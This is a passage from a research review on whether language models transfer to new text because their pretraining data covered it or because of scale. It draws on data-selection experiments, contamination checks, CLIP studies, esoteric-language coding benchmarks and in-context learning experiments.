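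For the largest models, the corpus with the lower unigram cross-entropy gave better results on all ten benchmarks. The table shows accuracies in per cent for two of them, ARC-Easy (school science questions) and HellaSwag (choosing how a description of an everyday scene continues).

| Corpus | ARC-Easy: UCE (bits) | Accuracy | HellaSwag: UCE (bits) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 11.19 | 73.7 | 11.21 | 46.6 |
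| DCLM | 11.55 | 70.2 | 11.06 | 48.5 |
| C4 | 11.65 | 60.8 | 11.04 | 49.0 |

The reversal shows that FineWeb-Edu is not the best corpus in every case. Each corpus contained more than 99.7% of every benchmark's vocabulary, so the differences come from how often the words occur in a corpus rather than which words it contains.

However, the measure predicts the order of the corpora much better than the size of the differences in accuracy. On ARC-Easy, FineWeb-Edu and DCLM are 0.35 bits apart and their accuracies differ by 3.5 points, while DCLM and C4 are only 0.10 bits apart and their accuracies differ by 9.4 points. Something other than word frequencies must be lowering C4's accuracy. The ten benchmarks also provide less evidence than ten independent tests would, because they show only three distinct orders of the corpora, and scores on one of them, MMLU, were close to chance. Among the smallest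 models, OpenWebText was an exception to the predicted order on SWAG, another test of everyday reasoning: its cross-entropy was slightly lower than C4's, but its accuracy was also lower, by about one point.

Kim and colleagues suggest that word frequencies matter because a model learns how common each word is before it learns finer patterns, and learns those patterns least well for rare words. But corpora with similar word frequencies also tend to have similar topics and styles, so comparing whole corpora cannot separate the effect of word frequencies from the effects of topic and style.

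### Choosing documents to match a benchmark

Next, they used a single corpus, DCLM, and varied how closely the training data matched the benchmarks. They pooled the words of seven target benchmarks and ranked every DCLM document by how much removing it would change the unigram cross-entropy. Documents full of words that the benchmarks seldom use ranked low. They kept the top 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of the documents and trained a 1.34-billion-parameter model on 70 billion tokens from each selection, with three runs per selection. They also tested the models on four other benchmarks to check whether the selected text was just better in general.

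| Documents kept | UCE on targets (bits) | Accuracy on targets | Accuracy on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 11.08 | 58.9 | 46.6 |
| 80% | 10.93 | 61.0 | 46.0 |
| 60% | 10.87 | 61.9 | 47.3 |
| 40% | 10.84 | 62.2 | 46.3 |
| 20% | 10.80 | 62.5 | 46.2 |

Accuracy on the target tasks rose almost linearly, by about 14 points per bit ($r = -0.997$), but showed no such trend on the other tasks. The correlation comes from five averages spanning only 0.27 bits, which doesn't justify expecting a 14-point gain from a full bit. Still, making the benchmarks' words about 21% more frequent raised accuracy by 3.6 points with the same model size and amount of training. On FineWeb-Edu, the slope was about 8 points per bit, and most of the gain came from discarding the worst-matching fifth of the documents.

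Copied test questions explain little of this. The researchers removed documents that shared 13-word sequences with the benchmarks, then repeated the selection and training, and 3.4 of the original 4.1 points in that run remained.

They also reversed the roles of the tasks, using a larger model. Selecting documents from DCLM for three of the other tasks lowered accuracy on the original seven by 1.7 points compared with random selection, whereas selecting for the seven had raised it by 3.3. The filter therefore does more than find text that is good in general. However, matching had a task-specific benefit only for the seven, since the two selections did almost equally well on the three tasks, at 59.6% and 59.4%, against 58.4% for random documents.

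It is less clear that word frequencies are what help performance. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* includes a comparison with BETR, a method from *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025). BETR represents benchmark questions and a sample of documents as vectors that reflect their meaning, and ranks the documents by similarity to the questions. It then trains a fast classifier to extend the ranking to the whole corpus. This method is closer to matching the kind of document than to matching word frequencies. An older method, DSIR, instead favours documents whose words and word pairs resemble the target's.

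On DCLM, both methods' selections had a unigram cross-entropy of 11.08 bits, compared with 11.17 for random documents and 10.92 for Kim and colleagues' filter, measured on the full selections. In the 1.34-billion-parameter model, DSIR raised accuracy on the target tasks by 1.0 point and BETR by 4.1, slightly more than the filter's 3.6. At 14 points per bit, BETR's lower cross-entropy than random documents should have raised accuracy by only 1.3 points. Matching by meaning can evidently help without changing word frequencies much. However, BETR lowered accuracy on the other tasks by 5.2 points, mostly on a test of predicting the last word of a passage from a novel. In the larger model, the filter did better than BETR on the target tasks too.

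Unigram cross-entropy also fails to predict performance where word order matters. On BLiMP, a test of grammar, the 1.33-billion-parameter model trained on DCLM scored 61.0%, while those trained on C4 and FineWeb-Edu scored 80.5% and 80.9%, although DCLM had the lowest cross-entropy. Sentiment classification was not among the benchmarks. It might behave more like the tasks where the measure does predict performance, since single words like "boring" carry much of the sentiment, but word order still matters in phrases like "not boring".

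### Similarity across tasks and examples

*Data Similarity is Not Enough to Explain Language Model Performance* (Yauney, Reif and Mimno, 2023) tested the claim that models do better on whatever resembles their pretraining data. It found support for the claim in one setting and none in two others.

The supporting result came from translating a single task, in which Pythia-6.9B had to tell whether a post came from a Stack Exchange forum about bicycles or one about theoretical computer science. The model's pretraining corpus, the Pile, is mostly English. The English posts had the word frequencies closest to the Pile's, and the model classified them best. As the researchers translated more of each post into another language, accuracy tended to fall gradually. They found a similar pattern on a natural language inference dataset, at least for languages written in the Latin alphabet, but they could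 not use similarity in word frequencies to rank the other languages among themselves. Kim and colleagues later had the same difficulty with a non-English test of everyday reasoning.

Yauney and colleagues then compared different tasks, using the multiple-choice part of BIG-bench Lite, a varied collection of difficult problems. They tried six measures of similarity: one compared the frequencies of word pairs, three compared vectors representing the meaning of texts, and two used perplexity (the exponential of the cross-entropy loss), one on the questions and the other on the correct answers. They tested three models, two of them both with and without examples in the prompt, which gave 30 correlations between similarity and accuracy. None was significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

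The test was not very sensitive. The reported p-values imply about 16 tasks, so a correlation has to exceed roughly 0.7 to pass the corrected significance threshold. Flan-T5, the best of the three models, tended to score higher on tasks with word pairs more like those in its pretraining data. The correlation was 0.67 without examples and 0.64 with them, and Yauney and colleagues suggest a more targeted test of these results. The corresponding correlation for Pythia was only 0.06, so any such relationship does not hold for every model.

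Comparing examples within a task removes the effect of differences in difficulty between tasks. For each BIG-bench question, the researchers searched the entire Pile for the document closest to it in meaning. The questions that Pythia answered correctly were no closer to their nearest document than those it got wrong. The researchers also fine-tuned a T5 model on GLUE, the collection of tasks that includes SST-2, and again found no relationship between similarity and performance, whether they measured similarity to the pretraining data or to the fine-tuning examples.

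*An Analysis of Dataset Overlap on Winograd-Style Tasks* (2020) had reported the opposite for sentences where a model must work out what a pronoun refers to. Models did better on sentences that closely overlapped with pretraining text, but the paper notes that these sentences might have been easier for other reasons.

Yauney and colleagues illustrate the difference between similarity and difficulty with another version of the Stack Exchange task, in which the model must predict whether the author posted before or after noon. The posts came from the same source and were nearly as similar to the Pile as before, yet accuracy was no better than chance in any language. A post about a bent wheel contains many clues that it came from the bicycle forum but hardly any about the time of day. Similarity to the pretraining data cannot make up for a missing relation between text and label. This is an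 extreme case, since people would presumably fail too. It shows that similarity is not sufficient for good performance, but similarity may still matter.

The measures also disagreed. A task could look close to the pretraining data in its word pairs but distant in its meaning, so any claim that a model "has seen similar data" depends on the measure used.

Yauney and colleagues state that they have not disproved the similarity hypothesis. All the benchmarks may be close enough to the pretraining data that the remaining differences do not matter. Their models also had at most about 7 billion parameters, and if a model fails at nearly every task, its results cannot be used to work out what makes a task easier. They suggest pretraining on data constructed to be more or less similar to a chosen task, and Kim and colleagues later did essentially that.

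Two other studies found that similarity had little influence. *Understanding In-Context Learning via Supportive Pretraining Data* (2023) identified pretraining texts that help a model learn from examples in its prompt, then checked whether they came from the same domain as the task. These texts were not significantly closer to the task's domain than random pretraining text on any task, and for SST-2 they were less close. This finding concerns only the ability to use examples, so the model could still have learned to recognise sentiment from reviews. *Does Pretraining Teach Chemical Language Models Chemistry?* (2026) reports that models trained on written descriptions of molecules did about equally well on molecules that resembled their pretraining data and on molecules that did not. This result may not hold for text such as tweets, but it is a reason to test whether coverage explains performance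 even where the explanation seems obvious.

### How both results can hold

Kim and colleagues used the same benchmark with different corpora, so the questions were equally difficult in every comparison. Yauney and colleagues instead varied the questions while keeping the corpus fixed. Their one positive result came from the experiment that changed only the language of the task.

When many tasks are compared, differences in difficulty of 30 or 40 points can easily hide a three-point gain from similarity to the pretraining data. Suppose accuracy on an easy task is 90% with a poorly matched corpus and 93% with a well-matched one, while accuracy on a hard task is 55% and 58%. Matching adds three points on each task. But if the corpus used matches the hard task well and the easy one poorly, accuracy is 58% on the hard task and 90% on the easy one, and similarity seems to do harm.

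In their comparisons between examples, Yauney and colleagues looked for the single document closest to each question, while Kim and colleagues changed the make-up of the whole corpus. Looking only at the closest document could miss the effect of the wider corpus, because a model may learn to judge film reviews from a million opinions, none of them especially close to the review it is given.

*Mapping Overlaps in Benchmarks Through Perplexity in the Wild* compares models rather than tasks. For each of 89 benchmarks, it selects tokens from ordinary web text whose perplexity predicts how well 32 models perform, and it treats lower perplexity as a sign that a model has seen more related text. But larger models usually have lower perplexity too, so these predictions do not separate the effect of exposure from that of scale.

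A sentiment model may do worse on tweets than on reviews because its pretraining data contained fewer tweets, or because tweets are harder to label. Testing whether the amount of Twitter text in pretraining explains the gap requires keeping the test tweets fixed and changing the pretraining data.

### Facts, sums and translations

A corpus can use the same words as a benchmark without containing any of its answers. Several studies therefore count how often a question's terms appear together with its answer, which comes closer to measuring whether the pretraining data contained the task.

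Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, asked GPT-J-6B to multiply small numbers. With two worked examples in the prompt, its accuracy was more than 20 points higher when the first number was 24 than when it was 23, which is less frequent in the Pile. Accuracy averaged 36%, but was 78 points higher for the most frequent tenth of first numbers than for the least frequent tenth. For addition, the average was 88% and the difference was 17 points. Even the least frequent numbers occur millions of times. Part of the pattern may reflect difficulty, because common numbers like 10 and 20 are also easier to multiply by. When the model converted decades to years, which only requires adding a zero, it was nearly perfect with eight examples, and frequency hardly mattered.

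The evidence is stronger for facts. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the pretraining documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for the question of where Dante was born. The accuracy of BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, rose from 25% on questions with about 10 such documents to over 55% on those with about 10,000. Questions with fewer such documents were not harder for people, who did best on them when given the relevant text.

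Kandpal and colleagues also trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy dropped sharply on the questions that had lost many documents, so the relationship between the number of relevant documents and accuracy is probably causal. Among questions where the subject and answer rarely occurred together, the number of documents mentioning only one of them did not predict accuracy. Larger models have not removed the problem, and Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, describe persistent failures on rare and specialised facts.

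Sentiment is different, because a reader can work out the label from the text itself. The question is then whether frequency matters as much for a skill as for a fact. Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization v.s. Memorization*, compared four tasks using Pythia models with 13 million to 12 billion parameters. For each task, they collected pairs of related phrases, one from the question and one from the answer. In translation from German, such a pair might be "Morgen" and "Tomorrow". They estimated how strongly the pretraining data link the two as

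$$P_{\text{data}}(s^y \mid s^x) = \frac{C(s^x, s^y)}{C(s^x)},$$

where $C(s^x, s^y)$ counts how often both phrases occur in the same document and $C(s^x)$ counts how often the first occurs at all. If "Morgen" occurs 1,000 times, 300 of them in a document with "Tomorrow", the estimate is 0.3. They then took the probability that the model gives to "Tomorrow" when it translates an actual sentence. Distributional memorisation is the rank correlation between the two sets of probabilities over all pairs. It is 1 if the model's probabilities put the pairs in exactly the same order as the counts do, and 0 if the orders are unrelated.

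The results differed by task:

| Task | Correlation with pretraining frequencies | As models grow |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia questions) | Strongest, above 0.35 | Rises |
| MMLU (exam questions) | Weaker, especially on questions that require reasoning | Falls |
| WMT (translation) | Not significant | Larger models write more word pairs never seen together |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | Not significant | Order agrees less with the counts |

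In slides on this work, Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2025) give an example of what a model can do without matching frequencies in its pretraining data. The sentence "The color of the sky is the same as the ocean" may be very rare, but a model that has learned the colours of the sky and the ocean can still complete it.

Coverage can still matter when the correlation is low. In all four tasks, sufficiently large models generally did better when the pretraining data contained more of the relevant pairs. In translation, the models did better in languages with more such pairs, even though their probabilities for particular phrases did not follow the counts. More relevant text can help a model learn a skill that it then applies to combinations it has never seen. The mathematics result is weak evidence because the Pythia models solved fewer than 5% of the problems, so the researchers had to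 score the wording of their solutions instead.

Wang and colleagues also rewrote the instructions to use phrases that were more or less common in the pretraining data. Pythia-12B answered 28.7% of the trivia questions correctly with common phrases and 23.2% with rare ones. On mathematics, rarer phrases seemed slightly better, but the largest difference was 1.6 points, which is too small to conclude much about reasoning.

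Sentiment classification, which is not one of the four tasks, is probably more like translation than trivia, since a model has to handle familiar words in new combinations rather than recall a particular fact. If so, large amounts of opinionated text in pretraining should help, but the model could classify a tweet correctly even if it didn't resemble any particular pretraining document.

### Two sets of tweets

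A direct test on sentiment is harder to find. In *Foundation Model's Embedded Representations May Detect Distribution Shift*, Vargas, Tsou and colleagues (2023) studied GPT-2 on Sentiment140, a dataset with two quite different collections of tweets. The larger one has 1.6 million tweets, labelled automatically as positive if they contained ":)" and negative if they contained ":(". The dataset's creators then deleted the emoticons. The smaller one has 359 tweets about chosen subjects, labelled by hand.

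Both collections contain tweets, but the tweets differ substantially. A linear classifier using GPT-2's features correctly identified which collection a tweet came from 91% of the time. With features from an untrained network with random weights, accuracy was still 87%, so some of the differences must be superficial.

Vargas and colleagues trained sentiment classifiers on each collection, either by fine-tuning the whole model or by linear probing, which leaves GPT-2's features unchanged. The table gives the classifiers' percentage accuracy on tweets not used in training.

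| Trained on | Method | Emoticon-labelled tweets | Hand-labelled tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emoticon-labelled tweets | Linear probing | 76.4 | 78.7 |
| Emoticon-labelled tweets | Fine-tuning | 83.5 | 84.1 |
| Hand-labelled tweets | Linear probing | not reported | 86.3 |
| Hand-labelled tweets | Fine-tuning | not reported | 83.7 |

Contrary to the usual pattern, the models trained on emoticon-labelled tweets did at least as well on the hand-labelled tweets as on their own collection. Vargas and colleagues conjecture that the hand-labelled tweets are closer to GPT-2's pretraining data, which would make the emoticon-labelled ones in a sense further out of distribution, even for a model fine-tuned on them. This is the coverage explanation applied to sentiment, but they do not measure how similar either collection is to the pretraining data.

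Noisy labels would explain the result just as well. Vargas and colleagues list doubtful cases from the larger collection. One tweet, "Just another SARS is coming...", is labelled positive, and others contain only a username once the emoticon is removed. No classifier can reliably label such tweets correctly, whatever its pretraining data contained. With 359 test tweets, sampling error is also about two points, so it is safer to conclude that accuracy did not fall than that it rose.

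They also argue that the features GPT-2 learned from emoticon-labelled tweets did not help on hand-labelled ones, because linear probing with 300 hand-labelled tweets scored higher than fine-tuning on 20,000 emoticon-labelled tweets. That comparison changes both the training data and the method. When both methods used emoticon-labelled tweets, fine-tuning scored 84.1% on the hand-labelled tweets and linear probing scored 78.7%. The 300 tweets probably helped because they came from the same source as the test tweets and had cleaner labels.

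The experiment does show that pretraining mattered, since linear probing on the same hand-labelled tweets reached only 57.8% with random features instead of GPT-2's. Having people relabel a sample of the emoticon tweets would help test whether coverage explains the missing gap. If GPT-2 still did worse on the relabelled tweets than on the hand-labelled collection, label noise could not be the whole reason.

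## What happens when the test material is missing from pretraining

If models transfer because their pretraining data already contained text like the test material, they should fail on material that the data lacked. The reviews and tweets discussed so far cannot test this prediction, because the models had probably seen plenty of similar text. A test needs material missing from pretraining, but for most large models only the developer can check what is missing.

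### Ruling out contamination

A test of transfer must first rule out contamination. A film review from a public dataset may also appear on a web page next to its star rating. A model that has memorised the page can give the right label without judging the review, so its score is not evidence of transfer.

Researchers with access to the pretraining data can search it for long word sequences that also occur in the test, as Kim and colleagues did with 13-word sequences. This search misses paraphrases and translations, and it flags harmless overlaps such as famous quotations.

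Researchers without access to the pretraining data need indirect evidence of whether it included a test set. One method uses the order of the items in a published dataset. This order usually carries no information, so if a researcher compares it with 99 random shuffles, a model that was not trained on the dataset should have only a 1% chance of assigning the published order the highest probability. If the published order does rank first, that is good evidence of contamination. The method requires access to the model's probabilities, and it can miss contamination if the model was trained on the items separately or in another order.

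Another method is to write new test items of the same kind. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) cites a comparison in which some models scored up to 8% higher on GSM8k, a public set of school mathematics problems, than on GSM1k, a newly written counterpart. Such a gap suggests contamination only if the two sets are equally hard.

All these methods can find contamination, but none can show that a model with secret training data is free of it. Testing the model on texts written after its data cutoff, the date of its newest training text, partly solves this problem. The model cannot have memorised those texts, provided that the stated cutoff also holds for the later stages of training. LiveCodeBench, for example, keeps adding newly published programming problems.

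Texts written after a model's training cutoff are usually similar to older ones. A tweet from December 2026 cannot be in data collected in 2025, though millions of tweets like it may be. Testing on new texts can therefore rule out contamination even when pretraining covers them as well as it covers the old ones. New texts may also differ in difficulty or contain new slang, so lower accuracy on them does not prove that a model had memorised the old ones.

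### Evidence from image models

Some of the most direct evidence on coverage comes from work on images rather than text. Much of it involves CLIP, a model pretrained on captioned images, because researchers can train versions of it on public datasets and search those datasets for pictures similar to the test images.

Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, summarise the earlier findings. Fang and colleagues (2022) found that diverse pretraining data were critical for accuracy on shifted versions of ImageNet. Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2024) found that zero-shot CLIP did better on test images that closely resembled a pretraining image, as the coverage explanation predicts. Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2025) found that whether pretraining included the test domain substantially affected later transfer.

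In a more direct test in the 2024 work, Mayilvahanan and colleagues retrained CLIP without the pretraining images that most resembled the test sets. Accuracy fell on some test sets but stayed high overall, so those images could not explain most of CLIP's robustness.

Teterwak and colleagues studied what happens after fine-tuning. They used five datasets from the DomainBed benchmark, each with images from several domains, such as sketches, product photos or wildlife-camera images. They fine-tuned the model on some domains and tested it on another. For each test image, they found the most similar image in LAION-400M, a public collection of 400 million captioned images. The similarity between the two images predicted accuracy only weakly, much as Yauney and colleagues found with the closest document in the Pile.

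Another measure predicted accuracy far better. CLIP turns both images and phrases into vectors, and the alignment score of an image $I$ with the phrase $T$ that names its correct label is the cosine similarity of the two vectors before fine-tuning:

$$\mathrm{Alignment}(I,T) = \frac{f_I(I)^\top f_T(T)}{\|f_I(I)\|\,\|f_T(T)\|}.$$

After fine-tuning, accuracy was almost zero on some groups of low-scoring images and nearly perfect on high-scoring ones. Teterwak and colleagues discarded images with scores below 0.15, because too many had wrong labels, and those above 0.4, because these often contained the label as written text. They called the remaining images "in-pretraining" if they scored at least 0.21 and "out-of-pretraining" if they scored lower. On the in-pretraining images, recent fine-tuning methods sometimes beat a model trained on the test domain itself. Every method did poorly on the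 out-of-pretraining images, and CLIPood, a recent method, did slightly worse on them than a combination of older ones.

The names of the two groups are misleading, however. A low score means that CLIP had not learned to connect the picture with its label. The pretraining data might have lacked such pictures, or it might have contained many that were too dark or cluttered to learn from. The experiment shows that fine-tuning did little to correct the failures left over from pretraining, but not that missing data caused them.

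### Typos in a model that never saw them

*At the Edge of Understanding* studies one of the few language models whose pretraining data is known to lack a particular kind of text, a small model trained on stories without typos. The researchers examined it with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. When every word contained a typo, nearly 30% more features were active than for clean text. This shows that the model processed misspelt text differently, but not how much worse the model's predictions became.

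Larger models have certainly seen typos in pretraining, since the web is full of them, yet adding typos to MMLU's exam questions still lowered their accuracy. With typos in 5% of the words, Llama 3.1 8B dropped from 66.7% to 51.0%, GPT-4o mini from 82.1% to 74.9% and GPT-5-thinking-nano from 91.3% to 86.5%. Seeing typos in pretraining evidently did not make these models robust to them. Oddly, GPT-4o mini lost seven points when 5% of the words had typos and only six more when the share rose to 75%. Something else about the altered questions may have contributed to the first drop.

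### Rare programming languages

Programming allows a cleaner comparison because researchers can set the same problem in a common language and a rare one and check both answers automatically. EsoLang-Bench has 80 problems, from adding two integers to finding the longest increasing subsequence of a list. Models must solve them in five esoteric, or deliberately strange, languages. Brainfuck has eight commands for changing a strip of memory cells. Befunge-98 programs run in all directions across a grid, and Unlambda builds everything from a few functions. In Whitespace, only spaces, tabs and line breaks have meaning. Shakespeare programs look like the dialogue of a play.

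Sharma and Chopra gave five models each language's documentation and counted a problem as solved only if the program passed all six tests. The best models solved every problem in Python and JavaScript. In the esoteric languages, no score exceeded 11.2%, and the models solved only problems from the easiest of four levels. Adding three solved examples to the prompt raised accuracy by an average of 0.8 points, which was not statistically significant. An earlier version of *EsoLang-Bench* concluded that in-context learning mainly activates what a model already knows.

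Examples helped more when the new language resembled a familiar one. *In-Context Learning for Esoteric Programming Languages* (2025) tested four other languages, including Pyth, which is derived from Python. Sharma and Chopra report that examples raised accuracy on Pyth from 16.7% to 30.8%.

Soon afterwards, one of the same models solved nearly all the problems, although the earlier results had looked like strong support for the coverage explanation. *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026) tested six models as agents that could edit files, run programs any number of times, keep their work from one problem to the next and make up to three submissions per problem. The table gives the percentage of problems that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 solved at its highest reasoning setting. Sharma and colleagues left out Unlambda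 because its interpreter was too slow.

| Language | Public repositories | Documentation only | Up to five attempts with error messages | As an agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | 2,028 | 2.5 | 6.2 | 98.8 |
| Whitespace | 125 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Befunge-98 | 86 | 2.5 | 11.2 | 100 |
| Unlambda | 25 | 0 | 1.2 | not tested |
| Shakespeare | 11 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 100 |

The repository counts are from GitHub, which had 684,596 Python repositories. They are a rough proxy for pretraining coverage, and their order does not match that of the first scores. Befunge-98 had the highest score despite having fewer repositories than Brainfuck or Whitespace. The languages are also difficult in themselves, so the drop from Python does not isolate the effect of coverage.

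GPT-5.4's pretraining was the same in both tests, so the low scores showed what the model could do with documentation and a few attempts rather than a fixed limit set by its pretraining data.

The agents' success still depended partly on pretraining coverage of another language, Python. On Brainfuck and Befunge-98, the strongest agents often wrote a Python program that generated the required code. In one case, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 1,884 bytes of Brainfuck directly, which failed the tests. It then wrote a Python generator whose 24,500 bytes of Brainfuck passed them all. Python let the agent name memory cells and reuse working code, while in Brainfuck it had to track every position itself.

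When Sharma and colleagues banned such generators, GPT-5.4 fell from 79 to 29 solved Brainfuck problems out of 80, and Opus 4.6 fell from 64 to 27. Generators written in JavaScript or Rust worked about as well as Python ones for GPT-5.4, and only Rust was noticeably worse for Opus. By writing generators, the agents had turned an unfamiliar problem into a familiar one. Even without them, GPT-5.4 solved 36% of the Brainfuck problems, compared with at most 6.2% in the earlier test, so running and correcting programs also helped.

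Weaker models had the same tools and gained much less. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 81% of the Whitespace problems but no more than 8% in any other language. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still solved only 12 Brainfuck problems when given written advice to build a generator, but it solved 64 when given a small library of Python helper code. Haiku solved only seven with the same library. A model therefore needs more than the right idea and an interpreter to make up for thin coverage of a language in pretraining.

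No EsoLang-Bench scores for models from late 2026 appear to have been published. The closest results are for languages that are less common than Python but far from missing in pretraining. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Advancing coding in low‑resource programming languages* reported progress on COBOL, Fortran and Visual Basic. Daws (2026), in *OpenAI reports 87.4% MultiLangBench pass rate for GPT-6 Astra*, gives that model's average test pass rate across 20 languages. OpenAI worked specifically on such languages, so the result may partly reflect better coverage. New EsoLang-Bench scores would also be hard to interpret, because Sharma and Chopra published the problems and test cases, which may now be in training data. For now, the June 2026 results are enough reason not to claim that the best models fail wherever coverage is thin.

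### New functions in the prompt

Esoteric languages are rare in pretraining data, but training a small model from scratch lets researchers test it on a task that was certainly absent from its training data. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Can In-Context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-Distribution Tasks?*, trained versions of GPT-2 on sequences of numerical inputs and outputs. Each sequence followed a new function, but each model was trained on only one type of function: linear, quadratic or computed by a small neural network. The model had to work out the function from the examples and predict the next output.

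On new functions of the type it had trained on, each model's error was close to zero. On other types, the model behaved as though it were fitting a function of its own type to the examples. Suppose the examples are (1, 1) and (2, 4), from the function $y = x^2$. The best-fitting line through the origin has slope

$$w = \frac{1 \times 1 + 2 \times 4}{1^2 + 2^2} = 1.8,$$

so a model restricted to such lines predicts 5.4 for an input of 3, where the right answer is 9. More examples would give it a better line but never a curve.

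This seems to conflict with the finding that language models can learn arbitrary labels, such as "foo" for positive reviews and "bar" for negative ones. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model can do this without learning a new task, by finding an earlier review with the same sentiment and copying its label. They imitated the process with a task in which the model had to estimate a linear function, find an example with a similar result and copy that example's label. Models trained with a larger set of labels did better on labels they had never seen.

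When the underlying function was quadratic instead, training with more labels made no difference. The models had learned from the varied labels to copy any label, but they had not learned a new type of function. The kind of variety in the training data therefore matters as well as the amount.

Wang and colleagues also tested Llama-3-8B, which had ordinary pretraining on text. They created random linear rules that assigned word vectors to ten labels, and the model's accuracy stayed close to the 10% expected from guessing. It did much better when it only had to find an earlier copy of the same vector and repeat its label. The comparison may be too harsh, because Llama's word vectors have 4,096 components. If the rules used all of them, even an ideal learner could have recovered a rule only roughly from the prompt's 1,000 or so examples. The result is also weak evidence about the much stronger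 models of late 2026.

### How variety can produce a general rule

In one experiment, models did succeed on cases that were completely missing from training. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small models to continue abstract patterns. Each prompt shows one complete example of the pattern ABA or ABB, then the first two tokens of another. After "cat box cat sun red", the right answer is "sun", because the pattern is ABA. After "cat box box sun red", it is "red". (Li and Webb used arbitrary tokens instead of words.)

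In the most restrictive version, half the vocabulary (say, "cat" and "sun") appeared only in role A during training, and the other half (say, "box" and "red") only in role B. A model can then take a shortcut by copying the fourth word whenever the third is an A word, and the fifth word otherwise.

The test then reversed the words' roles. After "box cat box red sun", the pattern is still ABA and the answer is "red". But "box" was always a B word in training, so the shortcut gives "sun". A word's role in training is therefore a spurious feature.

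Models with a vocabulary of 100 tokens failed this test, while those with a larger vocabulary passed it. Models with 100 tokens did well if every token had appeared in both roles, so the smaller vocabulary was not a problem in itself.

Coverage cannot explain the difference, because the models that generalised better had seen a far smaller share of the possible prompts. With separate roles for the two halves of a 100-token vocabulary, there are $2 \times (50 \times 49)^2$, or about 12 million, possible training prompts. The training set had five million, about 42% of them. With 10,000 tokens, there are about $1.2 \times 10^{15}$ possible prompts, so five million is one in 250 million. Neither training set contained any prompts with the roles reversed.

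A likely reason is that the shortcut requires the model to learn the role of every token separately, which is easy for 100 tokens but harder for 10,000. Comparing the third token with the first two works for any vocabulary, so with many tokens it becomes the easier way to reduce the loss. A model that has learned to compare tokens no longer depends on which roles they had in training.

Li and Webb checked for such a rule inside the models. They averaged the activations at the third token over many ABA prompts, giving $e_A$, and over many ABB prompts, giving $e_B$. In a new ABA prompt, they replaced the activation $z$ at that position with $z - e_A + e_B$. If the model represents the pattern separately from the tokens, its answer should switch to the one for ABB. The share of answers that switched fell from 98% when no tokens had fixed roles to nearly zero when all tokens had them.

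Other kinds of variety had similar effects. Without fixed roles, the change switched 5% of answers with a vocabulary of 100 tokens and nearly all answers with 500 or more, measured when the models first reached 95% accuracy. With 100 tokens, training on ten patterns instead of two raised the share of switched answers from 5% to 95%. Much longer training also raised it without added variety, so a small vocabulary delayed the general mechanism but did not rule it out. A simple network without attention behaved the same way in the reversed test, so the type of network mattered little.

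These models are tiny compared with a language model trained on the web, and their task has an exact rule. The same reasoning may still apply to sentiment, which has no such rule. In reviews of headphones, "light" is usually praise, and a model trained only on these could learn to treat the word as positive. If it were also trained on reviews of meals, novels and jackets, a model relying on the word itself would have to learn a separate meaning for each. Working out from the rest of the text whether the writer is pleased helps with all of them, and with products that aren't in the training data.

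### Covering the cases or covering the variety

The coverage explanation can therefore mean two things. In the narrow version, a model does well on tweets because it has seen many tweets. Such exposure clearly isn't always necessary, since Li and Webb's models handled kinds of prompts that never occurred in training. In the broader version, the pretraining data must vary enough for a general rule to predict text better than a collection of special cases. The test material can then be missing from pretraining, provided that the rule still applies to it.

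The broader version also explains the failures with quadratic functions. Those models were trained on many labels but only one type of function, so nothing in their training favoured a rule that would cover another type. For tweets, the useful variety might be opinions written with varied length, spelling and formality, whether or not any came from Twitter.

An experiment could distinguish the two versions by training three models of the same size on equal amounts of text. The first model's data would include tweets, the second's would replace them with forum posts and chat messages, and the third's would contain no informal writing. If the narrow version is right, the second model should be much less accurate on tweets than the first. If the broader version is right, the second should be only slightly less accurate than the first, and the third should be much less accurate than both. Researchers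 would have to make these predictions in advance, because after any failure they could easily say that the training data had the wrong kind of variety.

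## What more parameters, data and computation contribute

According to the scale explanation, larger models transfer better because they learn features that carry over to new kinds of text. The sentiment results give this only mixed support. Hendrycks and colleagues found that larger versions of BERT did not have smaller generalisation gaps, and in BOSS a T5 model with 3 billion parameters did little better on tweets than a smaller one. But those comparisons mainly changed the number of parameters. Larger models are usually also trained on more text, more kinds of text and with more computation, and any of these could improve transfer.

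### Why the parts of scale grow together

Training a model with $N$ parameters on $D$ tokens takes roughly $C = 6ND$ arithmetic operations, so an experiment that changes the number of parameters must also change the amount of text, the amount of computation, or both. For example, doubling the parameters doubles the computation if the text stays the same, and keeping the computation fixed instead requires halving the text.

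Developers usually train larger models on more text, because training a large model on little text wastes computation. A common rule of thumb is 20 tokens per parameter, so a model ten times larger gets ten times the text and 100 times the computation. Collecting that much more text usually requires more sources, so the text also becomes more varied.

Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, list the figures for several families of models:

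| Model | Parameters (billions) | Tokens (billions) | Operations (10²¹) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, small version | 0.35 | 300 | 0.64 |
| GPT-3, largest | 175 | 300 | 315 |
| Gopher | 280 | 325 | 546 |
| Chinchilla | 70 | 1,340 | 563 |
| PaLM, smallest | 1 | 40 | 0.24 |
| PaLM, second smallest | 8 | 780 | 37 |
| PaLM, largest | 540 | 780 | 2,530 |

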